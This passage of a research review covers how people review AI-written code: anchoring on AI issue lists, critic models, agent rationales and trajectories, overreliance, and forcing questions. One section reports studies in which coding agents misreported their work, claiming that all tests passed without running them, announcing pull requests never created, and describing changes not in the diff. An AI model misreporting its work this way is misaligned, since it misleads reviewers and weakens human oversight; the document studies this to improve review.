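The figure for a second reviewer, the benchmark, was about 1.5. The comparison is only illustrative, because it combines median detection rates with mean times, and the true added time could be close to zero for either list. The figure of 8 is also an upper limit that no real tool can reach, because the researchers already knew the answers. Most of these issues were maintenance problems, so even two extra issues may not include a bug.

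*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomized trials at Meta in which checking machine output also took reviewers' time. An AI system turned reviewers' comments into proposed patches. When reviewers could see the patches, total time in review rose by 3.0%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.095), and engineers said they felt obliged to check the patches before accepting a change. The team then collapsed the patches by default for reviewers, who could still open them, and found no slowdown. But a team may want reviewers to check the patches, and the trials' time figures don't show whether that checking caught anything.

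### Whether the list narrowed the search

Tufano and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement partly to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one is given, in this case the places listed. If reviewers had found half of the issues missing from the GPT-4 list, their total would have been about 71% (42% from the list plus 29% of their own), but they found hardly any of them.

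But the issues that GPT-4 missed may be ones that people usually miss too. If reviewers would have found everything on the list without it, the list wouldn't help them find more, even if they searched just as hard with it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how often people with and without the list found the issues that GPT-4 missed.

Unaided reviewers together commented on 484 distinct lines, compared with 371 for those who had the GPT-4 list, which suggests anchoring. In the Java version of the number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues at places that neither of the others mentioned, while three reviewers with the GPT-4 list raised three such issues. Part of this difference arises because two reviewers, on average, shared each list, so any items they both kept fell on the same lines.

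The comparison is cleaner for the complete list, because every entry on it was an injected issue. Reviewers with that list reported an average of 9.6 issues, 4.0 of them from the list, so they found about 5.6 others. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7, including about two injected issues, so they found about 5.7 others. On these rough averages, people with the complete list found about as many unlisted problems as people without it, although they took longer. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of anchoring, but not of a large effect on how many problems people find.

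### One comment from an earlier reviewer

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested the effect of a single comment that participants believed came from an earlier human reviewer. The researchers expected a comment on one type of bug to make people find more bugs of that type and fewer of other types.

Each of 85 developers reviewed one short Java change online. The change had three seeded bugs, two of the same type and one of a different type. A random half of the participants saw a comment pointing out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers checked whether participants found the other matching bug and whether they found the bug of the different type.

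In one version, the comment concerned a parameter that might be null, meaning that it holds no object. The program crashes if the code uses such a parameter. Reviewers rarely look for this because they assume the calling code has checked. In the other version, the comment concerned a corner case in the algorithm, which reviewers usually do look for.

| Comment about | Bug to find | Found with comment | Found without |
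|---|---|---|---|
| Null parameter | Same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null parameter | Other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the 50-point gain in the top row is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind people of bugs they would otherwise overlook, without distracting them from other bugs. The first claim is well supported, at least for the type of bug in the top row, but the second is less certain because people who saw a comment did slightly worse on the other type of bug in both versions. Across both versions, they found that other type in 63% of reviews, compared with 71% for people who saw no comment. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 29 percentage points to a gain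 of 11.

These results are compatible with some anchoring in the later experiment. Someone given a single comment knows that the search has barely begun, but a list of nine looks much more like a finished review, and checking it takes time that people could have spent searching. The outcomes also differ, since Spadini and colleagues counted whether people found a second bug like the one in the comment and Tufano and colleagues didn't. An entry about an unusual type of fault might therefore help people find other examples of it, even if the list as a whole keeps their search near the places it mentions. Nobody has tested this with machine-written lists.

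### Showing the list after an independent review

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the list only after they submit their own comments, which is a mild form of having people commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's. This should keep the list from anchoring the reviewer's initial search, and it keeps a record of what the reviewer found alone. It can't save time, because the reviewer does a complete review and then also reads the list.

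They didn't test the proposal. On their figures, adding a list that catches 42% of issues to a review that catches 50% would raise detection to 71% if people and GPT-4 missed issues independently, but would leave it at 50% if GPT-4 found only what people had already found. For ordinary review comments, the overlap seems to be small. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human comments on 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that people had made, but it also raised many that they hadn't, about 40% of which were meaningful. This is a good reason to combine the two, although the reader would have to sort through additional comments that are mostly unhelpful.

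Developers may not like waiting for the AI's output. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools in a field experiment. One showed reviewers an AI summary with points of concern before the review, and the other was an assistant they could consult while reviewing as usual. Developers mostly preferred to see the AI's output first. The experiment measured their experience and not the defects they found, so it doesn't show which order catches more defects.

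### OpenAI's critic

In 2024, OpenAI gave lists of suspected problems to the contractors whose ratings it used to train ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to quote parts of a program and comment on what was wrong with them.

To get difficult test cases, the researchers paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers built a separate set from natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. These were easier to find and less severe.

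Other contractors, with a median of five years of Python experience, then reviewed the code alone or with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. Raters compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them, using a description of the known bug to check against.

**People alone** caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT, but their reviews contained the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues attribute the missed bugs mainly to shorter reviews, and also to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

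The critic alone caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. On the naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its reviews to human reviews 63% of the time.

**People with the critic** wrote much more comprehensive reviews than people alone, meaning they left out fewer serious problems. They did about as well as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. Raters preferred their reviews to those of unaided people 60% of the time.

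The contractors often improved the critic's list by deleting bad comments, but they less often added their own. In the experiment of Tufano and colleagues, reviewers also finished with roughly the injected issues that were on their list. The benefit to people differed between the two studies, largely because the lists differed in quality. CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding bugs, while the GPT-4 lists were slightly worse than the developers.

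McAleese and colleagues also ran a test that was closer to deciding whether to approve a change. Contractors saw one correct and one faulty solution to a hard competition problem and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The critic's reviews looked comprehensive but made no significant difference, apparently because the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

All the programs were short, with no other files to consult. The authors warn that the setting doesn't represent the work of future agents.

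### How good the lists are in 2026

Review agents can now read a whole repository before they write their comments. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called CRBugBench to measure what these agents find. It contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large company repositories, each with a known bug that developers later fixed. A human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge in half of the open-source cases, and people discovered it afterwards in the rest.

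The agent gets the code as it was at the time, with the title and description of the pull request, but no hint that there is a bug. It lists its findings with the most severe first. Three language models then judge whether any finding matches the known bug. Yang and colleagues found that these verdicts agreed closely with their own on a sample of 40.

On the open-source tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 47.7% of the bugs in its top five comments. Claude Opus 5, about five months later, identified 71.9%, at an average cost of $2.97 and just under ten minutes per pull request. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The 64.2% is the best reason to use such lists, since these are real bugs that reached the shared code. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff alone and finding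 them more often required knowledge of the project.

Yang and colleagues report that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but they calculated this figure without testing people and the agent together. The benchmark was built so that human reviewers had caught all of the bugs in one half and none in the other. The agent caught 64.2% of the missed half, which gives (100% + 64.2%) ÷ 2 = 82.1%. This assumes that reviewers given the agent's list would still find everything they found without it and would accept every correct entry. The figure would be lower if reviewers anchored on the list and missed other bugs, or if they dismissed real bugs as false alarms.

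A better list changes how much a reviewer gains from confirming its entries, but it also makes searching for other defects less productive. Suppose a change has four defects and a reviewer finds half of whatever is there in 42 minutes. Without a list, the reviewer finds 2.9 defects per hour. If a list has already named 72% of them, the same search finds 0.8 new defects per hour. The real rate is probably lower, because agents tend to miss bugs that require knowledge from outside the diff, and people find these hard too. A reviewer may reasonably stop at the list for a small change, but in more important code the remaining defects may still justify the search.

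People and agents can also make the same mistake for the same reason. In a task from Selenium, a browser-testing project, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour. A human reviewer relying on the description could easily do the same. However, Yang and colleagues found that people were considerably better than agents at catching maintainability problems, after adjusting for differences between the tasks, and worse at catching severe bugs.

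### False alarms and longer lists

CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per pull request, and at most a few of these can describe the one known bug. The others may be real problems that nobody recorded, trivial complaints or problems that don't exist. When Yang and colleagues asked it for a more comprehensive review, it wrote about ten comments, but the share of known bugs caught by its top five comments hardly changed. Earlier models benefited from the same request, so a team would have to test its own model to find out how long a list is worth reading.

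In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), model reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty programs but wrongly rejected 14% to 16% of sound ones. If one program in ten is faulty, a batch of 100 would produce about 10 correct rejections and 13 or 14 wrong ones, so more than half of the warnings would be false.

In real projects, developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026). Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an agent started ended with its first comment. A low adoption rate doesn't prove that the suggestions were wrong, because developers may ignore good ones, especially when there are many. But the rate is far below the 89% of comments that reviewers kept in the study by Tufano and colleagues, where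 keeping a comment took no effort and nobody had to change the code.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI review didn't seem to find it any easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests either. But teams with the most pull requests may also be the most likely to adopt AI review, so this result doesn't show that AI review fails to help.

### Newer experiments with people

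No published experiment appears to have used models from 2025 or 2026 to repeat the comparison between reviewing with and without a list. Yang and colleagues still cite the GPT-4 experiment as evidence of how lists affect reviewers.

The closest recent test, in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026), covers only how people confirm entries on the list. A static analyser, a program that checks code against fixed rules without running it, found the suspected problems, and a language model only explained them. In an early study, 20 participants clearly preferred GPT-4's explanations to the analyser's own messages, but they were no better at judging which findings were real. The model sometimes explained a false alarm as if it were a genuine vulnerability.

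The researchers then replaced the single GPT-4 request with an agent that has to read the project's code and the rule behind the warning before explaining the warning. Twenty-four participants used both this tool and its predecessor. With the new tool, their odds of proposing a correct fix were 2.6 times higher, and they rated it easier to use. There was no measurable difference in how accurately they told real findings from false ones or in how long they spent on each finding. Johnson and colleagues consider these two null results uninformative, not evidence that the tools are equally good.

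Trust didn't rise either. In interviews, participants said they relied on their own reading of the code and valued the explanation because it took them to the right place quickly. They wanted the tool to find and explain problems while they judged the findings and applied the fixes. The experiment gave them findings to judge, so it doesn't show whether better explanations affect how likely people are to look for faults the analyser missed.

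## Showing the agent's reasons and work record

The agent that wrote a change can supply information that isn't in the finished code, such as why it chose one approach over another and which commands it ran. This could make it easier for reviewers to work out where the code might fail. It could also make them more willing to approve faulty code, because the account comes from the same system that made the mistake.

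### What an agent can supply with a diff

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty change to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's "isnull" database filter should accept only True or False. A coding agent had to make it reject everything else, so it added an error for any value "not in (True, False)". The change looks correct and came with its own test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the filter still accepts 1, and the change failed the project's official tests.

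An agent could send four kinds of material with such a change. The quoted examples are invented.

| Material | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "The filter now rejects non-boolean values. Added a test." | Whether the diff contains these changes, and whether it contains others |
| Rationale for the choices made | "I put the check in the filter itself so that every query goes through it." | Whether every query really does go through it |
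| Statement of what is left undone | "I did not update the documentation or test numbers." | Whether the gaps matter, and whether there are others |
| Trajectory | Files read, edits made, commands run and their output | Whether the tests ran after the last edit, and what they tested |

The agent writes the summary, the rationale and the list of unfinished work. A trajectory also contains output from other software, which is better evidence. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, argue that reviewers should be able to tell this output from what the agent wrote. They also want to show reviewers whether a passing check was one of the project's own tests or a script the agent wrote, and whether the agent changed the check between runs.

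### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept AI output without checking it are often making a strategic choice, weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer. On this theory, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier than doing the task unaided. Otherwise, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

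A simple way to write down the trade-off is that a check is worthwhile if

chance of a fault × chance that the check reveals it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose a reviewer thinks that a change has a 10% chance of being faulty, that a check would reveal the fault 60% of the time, and that a missed fault would create five hours of extra work. The reviewer can then expect the check to save 0.1 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. The reviewer would skip a check that takes 40 minutes, but would do it if an explanation cut the time to 10 minutes. An explanation that only sounds convincing can also discourage checking. If it lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a fault to 2%, the expected saving falls to less than four minutes.

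Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided. When the researchers instead described the path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. Most rationales from coding agents are also text that the reviewer has to match to the code.

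In another version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, which made checking almost unnecessary, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer also reduced overreliance, which fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

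This is good evidence for the theory in mazes, but there the explanation for a wrong suggestion always included a path that visibly broke the rules. An agent's rationale for faulty code often has no such visible error, and can be fluent and consistent with the code.

### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

Earlier experiments mostly found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance, and some found that they increased it. In the studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues review, explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations.

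*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for answers from a language model. When the model was wrong, participants who saw an explanation answered correctly 17.2% of the time, less often than those who didn't see one. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Some participants had distrusted answers without explanations because a single sentence felt incomplete, and adding an explanation removed this reason for doubt without showing whether the answer was true.

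None of these experiments tested code review. Running code is often easier than checking a factual answer, but understanding a large change takes far more work than tracing a path through a maze.

### The closest experiments with code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to code review. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some condition doesn't hold. Eighty-six Python programmers each judged ten assertions about the output of short functions, and they could see each function and its documentation. Half of the assertions were wrong. Some had no comment, and others had a machine-written comment that described the assertion exactly, too strictly, too loosely or incorrectly.

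Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Comments did not improve their accuracy overall, even when exact. Exact comments added about 20 seconds to each judgment, which otherwise took about 94 seconds.

When comments left out part of the condition, people judged 54.3% of the assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% when they had no comment. This difference may be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments. People were also more confident with the incomplete comments than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5). An agent's summary nearly always leaves something out, so it may also mislead code reviewers, although judging one assertion is a much smaller task than reviewing code.

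*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) used pull requests, but the explanations came from an AI reviewer, not from the agent that wrote the code. Thirty-four people reviewed nine small changes to a collection of Python algorithms, and GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Trust (1 to 5) | Seconds per review |
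|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.4 | 164 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 89% | 3.8 | 148 |
| The same, plus explanations attached to lines of code | 77% | 4.0 | 166 |

Adding reasons to the recommendation significantly raised agreement, and the fullest explanations raised trust. The differences in time were not significant. But every recommendation matched what the project had decided, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons helped people judge the code or just persuaded them. Agreement was lower with the fullest explanations than with reasons alone, though not significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Gao and colleagues suggest this might be because the detail gave people more to disagree with, and one participant did notice that the argument contradicted the recommendation. A test of overreliance would need some wrong recommendations, which the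 researchers propose for future work.

### A rationale that restates the code and one that a reviewer can test

The exact comments in the assertion experiment only restate the code in English. If an assertion is faulty, its exact comment repeats the fault, so comparing the two doesn't reveal it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about rationales that help a reviewer test the code.

The Django change shows the difference. Suppose the agent had sent this rationale:

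"I added a condition that raises an error when the value is not in (True, False), so the filter only accepts booleans."

A reviewer who compares the rationale with the diff will find that they match. To find the fault, the reviewer still has to think of a non-boolean value that passes the condition. The rationale doesn't make that easier, and its last few words may make the search seem unnecessary.

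Now suppose the rationale had made a claim about an edge case:

"The filter raises an error for every value except True and False, including the numbers 0 and 1."

The reviewer can test this in a few seconds by running `1 in (True, False)` in Python. The result is `True`, so the claim is false and the change is faulty. The claim helps even though it is wrong, because the reviewer can tell from it which input to try. In terms of the theory, it replaces an open-ended search with one quick check. Displaying the values that a program produces as it runs also makes checking easier.

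The agent still chooses which edge cases to mention. If the second rationale had named only text and dates, both checks would have passed, and the reviewer might have stopped there. A reviewer should therefore also try at least one case that the agent didn't mention.

Many reviewers already consider such cases. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% of practitioners said their own reasoning through critical cases was sufficient evidence to approve an AI-authored pull request, compared with 28.5% for a human-authored one. These figures are self-reported, and people may reason through fewer cases in practice.

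### How often descriptions misstate the change

A description can also be wrong about what is in the diff. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, January 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. It scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this score, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were highly inconsistent. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

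The true rate is probably higher. Two of the researchers read 600 of the descriptions to validate the score, and their published accuracy figures imply that it missed 19 of the 42 that were clearly misaligned. If the unflagged descriptions in this sample were typical, between 4% and 5% of all descriptions would be clearly misaligned. This estimate is rough because the researchers stratified the sample by agent, task and score. The score also can't detect false claims about behaviour, so a description claiming that the Django filter now rejects all non-boolean values would pass easily.

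To find out what kinds of mismatch occur, the researchers classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly misaligned:

- **Phantom changes (45.4%):** the description claims work that isn't in the diff.
- **Understated scope (22.0%):** the description omits significant changes.
- **Placeholders (18.8%):** the text is generic or unfinished.

The other five types made up the rest. Some phantom changes are easy to spot because the diff is empty, which the researchers advise reviewers to check first. Understated scope is harder to catch in a hurry, because the reviewer has to read the whole diff to find a change that the description doesn't mention. It was the most common type in refactoring, which should change the code but not what the program does.

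Projects merged 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This may mean that reviewers noticed the mismatch, but unfinished changes are also likely to be poorly described and rejected. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for size, task and agent, but they did not measure code quality.

Agents' reports to developers have similar problems. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message contained four claims. Some of this omission is unavoidable, because a useful summary has to be shorter than the log.

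The gaps matter more when the agent reports a result. One message ended with "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported a new pull request, although the log contained no command to create one. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. Simple matching rules had already failed to match these claims to the log, so the share of all claims with support is probably higher.

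When the agent's actions differed from its original plan, the messages also tended to resemble the plan more than the actions, so a reviewer may read about a step that the agent planned but never took. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review tools mark every reported result that no action in the log could have verified. If the agent reported "All tests pass", the tool would look for a test run, which is much less work than having a reviewer read the log.

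### Naming what is missing

Omissions are hard to find by reading a diff, because the diff only shows what the agent wrote. They are also common. Guo and colleagues collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, 76 of them because something was missing.

The researchers then tested what information helps a reviewer notice an omission. All of their reviewers were language models. In one test, they deleted a branch of logic from correct changes, leaving code that still ran. GPT-4.1 rejected 53% of 15 such changes without help and all of them when the researchers named the missing behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, went from 7% to 100%. An empty section with the same heading didn't have this effect, so the gain came from the content.

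The researchers knew what was missing because they had deleted it. In practice, someone or something has to find the omission first. Agents can sometimes do this themselves. In another test, their own reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had introduced, which is a good reason to ask an agent what it left undone. But an agent can't report an omission it hasn't detected, and its report is only useful if the agent is honest.

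Guesses about what might be missing are much less useful. On 32 real attempts, the researchers gave the models an organised account of the change, the requirements and possible gaps, which no independent check had confirmed. GPT-4.1 then rejected 91% of the faulty changes but also 86% of the acceptable ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

Giving the models the full trajectory didn't solve the problem either. It wasn't the best of the tested inputs for any of the six models, counting both missed faults and wrong rejections. Results from the official tests helped far more. With them, GPT-4.1 correctly judged all 122 attempts in another set. However, those tests also determined which attempts counted as correct, so this mainly shows that the model can use a decisive result when given one.

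### Giving reviewers the trajectory

Two papers from November 2026 are about making trajectories more useful. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the only reviewer of 339 changes that three coding models had made for 113 programming tasks. A language model had compared each change with a known good solution and listed 882 problems in total for the reviewer to find. When the researchers tried this way of listing problems on 100 pull requests by people, it recovered 81% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised.

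The reviewing model always had the diff and the repository. The researchers varied what else it got:

| Additional material | Share of all problems found | Share of problems that explain a failed task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Full trajectory | 25.9% | – |
| Messages between user and agent | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.4% | 40.4% |

To make the evidence-linked map, the reviewing model turned the trajectory into a short set of facts and questions before looking at the code. Each fact or question cited the step it came from, and the most important questions included a place in the code, a possible counterexample and a check to run. With the map, the model reported about as many problems as without it (1,994 compared with 1,945), so its better results didn't come just from writing more comments.

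An agent's stated assumption can help a reviewer decide what to test, even when the assumption is wrong. In one review, an agent adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts data into objects, had written in a message that the new code would still use any custom conversion functions developers had registered. The reviewing model tested this with a function that always returned an object containing 999. The new code returned one containing 1, so it had ignored the function.

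The comparison favours the trajectory, because it included the user's original request, while the model that had only the diff and the repository got no task description. Some of the gain may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do, which an ordinary reviewer can often find in the pull request or a linked issue. The request doesn't explain why the map did better than the full trajectory, since both included it. A more likely reason is that the model read only about 10% of the full trajectory.

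The map raised the share of known problems found by only 2 to 3 percentage points in code by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the fewest known problems, compared with 8 to 12 points in code by the other two models. The full trajectory slightly lowered the share found in GPT-5.6 Sol's code. In every comparison, the review without a trajectory found some problems that the review with the map missed, so reading the code independently was still useful.

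In the other November paper, Estes and colleagues compared eleven things that reviewers want to know with what a trajectory records. They didn't test people or models. A trajectory directly shows which agent and model made the change, but it gives only partial information about most of the other things. For example, it can show whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit, which is some evidence that the change was needed. It can also show whether the agent searched for code that depends on what it changed. The researchers propose short summaries in which every item links to the step that supports it.

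People may have more trouble with raw trajectories than models do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work outside programming. Participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of actions, but summaries could hide the errors. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note, a redesigned display that made the details easier to navigate improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

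No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned human code reviewers to work with or without a coding agent's rationale and then counted the defects they found. Estes and colleagues plan to compare reviewers who get the diff alone, the raw trajectory, or evidence the researchers have extracted, and to measure how often each group approves incorrect changes. A three-group experiment would need around 500 reviews to reliably show a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 65%. Some of the faulty changes should come with convincing rationales, because an explanation is most likely to do harm in those cases.

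## Requiring reviewers to explain or predict before they approve

Reviewers can skim an agent's rationale as easily as its code. A stricter approach makes them answer a question before approving a change, such as what the code returns for a given input. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think or commit to a judgment before accepting AI output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to pause or explicitly rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

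### How a committed answer exposes a fault

Suppose an agent adds this Python function to an online shop:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    """Return the number of pages needed to show all the items."""
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder. For 95 items at 10 per page, the function returns 9 + 1 = 10, which is correct. For 100 items it returns 10 + 1 = 11, although 10 pages are enough, so the shop shows an empty last page. This off-by-one fault appears only when the items exactly fill the last page, so if the agent's only test uses 95 items, it passes.

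A reviewer who reads the last line may assume that the 1 is there for the leftover items and move on. Suppose the reviewer instead has to write down the result for 100 items at 10 per page before running the code. Someone who goes by the purpose of the function writes 10, sees the program return 11, and learns before approving that either they misread the code or the code is wrong. Someone who works through the arithmetic writes 11 and may notice that 100 items fit on ten pages. Without a written answer, a reviewer could easily see 11 and not remember having expected anything else.

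The question "What does this function calculate?" is much weaker because a reviewer can copy the answer, "the number of pages needed", from the description. That answer is the same whether or not the code has the fault.

A reviewer may have to do several different things before approving, and each can expose this fault or miss it:

| Task | Question about the function | Answer that misses the fault | Answer that exposes it |
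|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | What does it return for 100 items at 10 per page? | "11", with no thought about whether 11 is right | "10", which the program then contradicts |
| Explain in one's own words | Why does it add 1? | "For the items left over after the last full page" | The same, followed by "but there may be none" |
| Name an assumption | What has to be true for the result to be right? | "The page size isn't zero" | "The last page is never full" |
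| Answer a quiz | Which of these four sentences describes the function? | The one that matches the description | None |

A multiple-choice quiz can also include questions about an output or an assumption, but an automatic quiz needs an answer key. If a language model derives the key from the faulty code, the key will list 11 as the correct answer for 100 items, and a reviewer can pass the quiz and approve the fault. Passing shows that the reviewer understands what the code does, but not that they know what it should do. It would be better to ask the reviewer both what the function should return for 100 items and what it does return.

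The choice of input matters just as much. At 10 items per page, only one item count in ten exposes the fault, so a reviewer asked to predict the result for a random count would usually miss it. A tool that can deliberately pick 100 has come close to finding the fault itself, and could have listed it as a suspected problem. An experiment on such questions would therefore need a group of reviewers who get the same hint as an ordinary comment, to show whether the hint or the act of answering helped.

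### An experiment with meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known experiment on forcing functions and AI, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argue that people rarely evaluate each AI suggestion separately and instead form a general impression of the system's competence. Interrupting that habit should make people look at the individual suggestion.

The 199 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was wrong a quarter of the time, because it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

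Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, in some cases along with a statement of how confident it was. The remaining participants had one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** they made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

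Each participant used two designs, with twelve scored meals in each. These were the results for the meals on which the AI was wrong:

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |

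The fall in overreliance from 64% to 48% is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the fall from 30% to 26% is not. Even with forcing, people did much worse on these meals than people without AI.

Forcing made no measurable difference over all meals, with people choosing the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt slightly when the AI was right, and the averages imply a drop there from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same rates would have made forcing slightly harmful overall, with 63% of choices correct compared with 66% without it. These estimates are rough, but they show that the value of forcing depends on how often the AI is wrong. In code review, approving a faulty change usually does more harm than rechecking a sound one, so forcing may still be worthwhile.

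The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which works best. Only the "update" design made people commit to an answer. None of them made people explain anything, although some later papers describe the experiment as if they had. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence for interrupting people, but only indirect evidence for demanding explanations.

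Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence for this trade-off is mainly correlational. Participants who liked or trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong, and those who found the task more difficult did better. Average ratings were fairly close. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5), but differences in trust and willingness to use the system were often not significant.

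The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among those low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Making code reviewers answer questions might therefore help most with people who already like to think things through, but it should help the others somewhat too.

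### Questioning an AI's plan

In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested questions that demand more thought. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews, with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready to use, some participants had to answer short questions about the plan. One group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, another had to consider how the outcome would change if a key step were different, and a third had to do both. A control group did neither.

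Questioning assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't increase the mental effort the task required. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a team that chose questions by reviewers' preferences could easily pick less effective ones. Combining the two kinds of question seemed to be ineffective or even harmful.

Coding agents also write plans, and a question about assumptions could reveal a misunderstanding before any code exists. If the plan for `page_count` were "divide the items into pages and add one page for the rest", a reviewer looking for assumptions might ask what happens when the items divide evenly. But many faults arise only when the agent writes the code, so questioning the plan can't reveal them. The participants also judged whether prose was ready to use, which is a looser standard than whether a function returns the right number.

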